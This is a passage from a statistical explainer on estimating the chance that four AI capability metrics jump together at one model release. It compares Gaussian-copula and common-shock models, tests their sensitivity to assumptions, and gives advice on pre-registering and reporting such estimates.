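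The annual figures depend heavily on which releases count as major. With 50 major releases a year, as in the first section, and each metric still jumping at 5% of them, the Gaussian figure would be 12% and the common-shock figure 36%.

Releases are also unlikely to be independent, because a new method can spread from one developer to the next within months. If joint jumps in the common-shock model always came in pairs, with two releases in the same year, and their average number stayed the same, the chance of a year with at least one would fall from 6.8% to about 3.4%.

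### What 30 releases would show

Data could in principle decide between the two models. Suppose an analyst has 30 releases and none of them is a joint jump. The likelihood of a model is the probability it gave to the data. For this record, it is

(1 − 0.0026)³⁰ = 0.92 for the Gaussian copula

(1 − 0.0087)³⁰ = 0.77 for the common-shock model

The record favours the Gaussian copula by a ratio of only 1.2 to 1, so an analyst who began with even odds would end up 55% confident in it. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 480 releases without a joint jump, or 60 years at eight a year. If one of the 30 releases had been a joint jump, the data would favour the common-shock model instead, by 2.8 to 1.

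However, counting only the releases at which all four metrics jump discards information. Releases at which exactly two jump are far more common, and they are more than three times as common under the Gaussian model as under the common-shock model. If the analyst records how many metrics jump at each release, the expected number of releases needed for odds of about 20 to 1 drops to around 120 if the Gaussian copula is right and 140 if the common-shock model is right.

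That is still 15 years or more. A record of 30 releases would typically give odds of about 2 to 1, and errors in the trend could easily outweigh such weak evidence. The analyst would also have compared only two models, and a Gumbel copula would give counts between those of the two.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time. In each row, the common-shock model has the same single and pair probabilities as the Gaussian copula, and a shock still triggers each metric with probability 0.90.

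| Change | Gaussian | Common shock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26% | 0.87% |
| Each metric jumps at 2% of releases | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| Each metric jumps at 10% of releases | 0.91% | 2.25% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 0.06% | 0.42% |
| Correlation of 0.7 | 0.79% | 1.53% |
| Three metrics, all of which must jump | 0.50% | 0.97% |
| Six metrics, all of which must jump | 0.10% | 0.71% |
| Any three of the four metrics | 1.21% | 1.27% |

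Among the uncertain inputs in the table, the correlation matters most. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 makes a joint jump 14 times as likely under the Gaussian copula and nearly four times as likely under the common-shock model. The threshold also has a large effect, but it is not uncertain, because the analyst chooses it when defining the event.

The choice of model matters more when joint jumps are less likely. The common-shock estimate is about twice the Gaussian one at a correlation of 0.7, and more than seven times as high at 0.3. The ratio also grows from 3.4 with four metrics to almost 7 with six, because a moderate factor may not lift every additional metric enough, whereas a powerful shock usually lifts them all.

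That depends on how likely the shock is to trigger each metric. If that probability were 0.70 instead of 0.90, and the analyst adjusted the other values to keep the single and pair probabilities unchanged, all four metrics would jump together at 0.55% of releases.

These comparisons also assume that the analyst knows the pair probability at the 95th percentile. In practice, a correlation over all releases is much easier to estimate, but it leaves the pair probability open. Frey and McNeil give a formula for joint defaults under the Clayton copula, which applies to joint jumps when the copula is reversed. With a Kendall's τ of 1/3, the equivalent of a Gaussian correlation of 0.5, its parameter θ is 1 and the chance that all four metrics jump is

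(4 × 0.05⁻¹ − 3)⁻¹ = 1/77, or 1.3%

The Gumbel copula with the same τ gives 1.4%. The Gaussian figure is still 0.26%, so the choice of copula now changes the answer by a factor of more than five. Knowing the pair probability would remove much of that gap, so even an imprecise estimate of it is worth making.

### How to report the result

An analyst should define the event before calculating the residuals, because reasonable definitions can lead to different conclusions. For example, Epoch AI found that three of four metrics accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models. That counts as a broad advance under an "any three" rule but not under an "all four" rule, so an analyst who chose the rule after seeing the result could decide the conclusion.

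The "any three" rule also does not specify which three metrics jumped. Babbs and Johnson give an example of four loans in which every pair has the same chance of defaulting together, but only one group of three ever defaults together. A report that uses this rule should therefore name the metrics that jumped.

The definition should state how the analyst will fit the trend and which releases count. Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways: record-setting models, the main numbered releases of three developers, the best score available each day, and daily values interpolated between records. It reached the same broad conclusions with all four, which makes them more credible than a result from one version chosen afterwards.

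In a study of benchmarks, Zhu fixed the analysis plan before capturing the leaderboard data, and kept to it. The plan and a digital fingerprint of the data file are public, so others can check that they have the same file. The fall after date adjustment just missed its threshold in the main sample, so Zhu reported the test as failed, even though a sample with one configuration per model would have passed.

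The result itself should be a range over several models, with the main assumptions beside it. With correlations from 0.3 to 0.7, the Gaussian and common-shock models give annual chances from about 0.5% to 12%. A report on the four metrics could therefore read:

We estimate a 0.5% to 12% chance that all four metrics will exceed their 95th percentiles at the same release during the next eight frontier releases. The correlation between their residuals, which we assume is between 0.3 and 0.7, has the largest effect on this estimate. At a correlation of 0.5, the estimate is 2% if the metrics follow a Gaussian copula and 7% if rare shocks cause most joint jumps. We assume that releases are independent and that each metric jumps at 5% of them.

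Nobody has estimated how likely this range is to contain the true value, so it is not a confidence interval. A single figure such as 5% would hide the fact that the data can't yet distinguish between the models.
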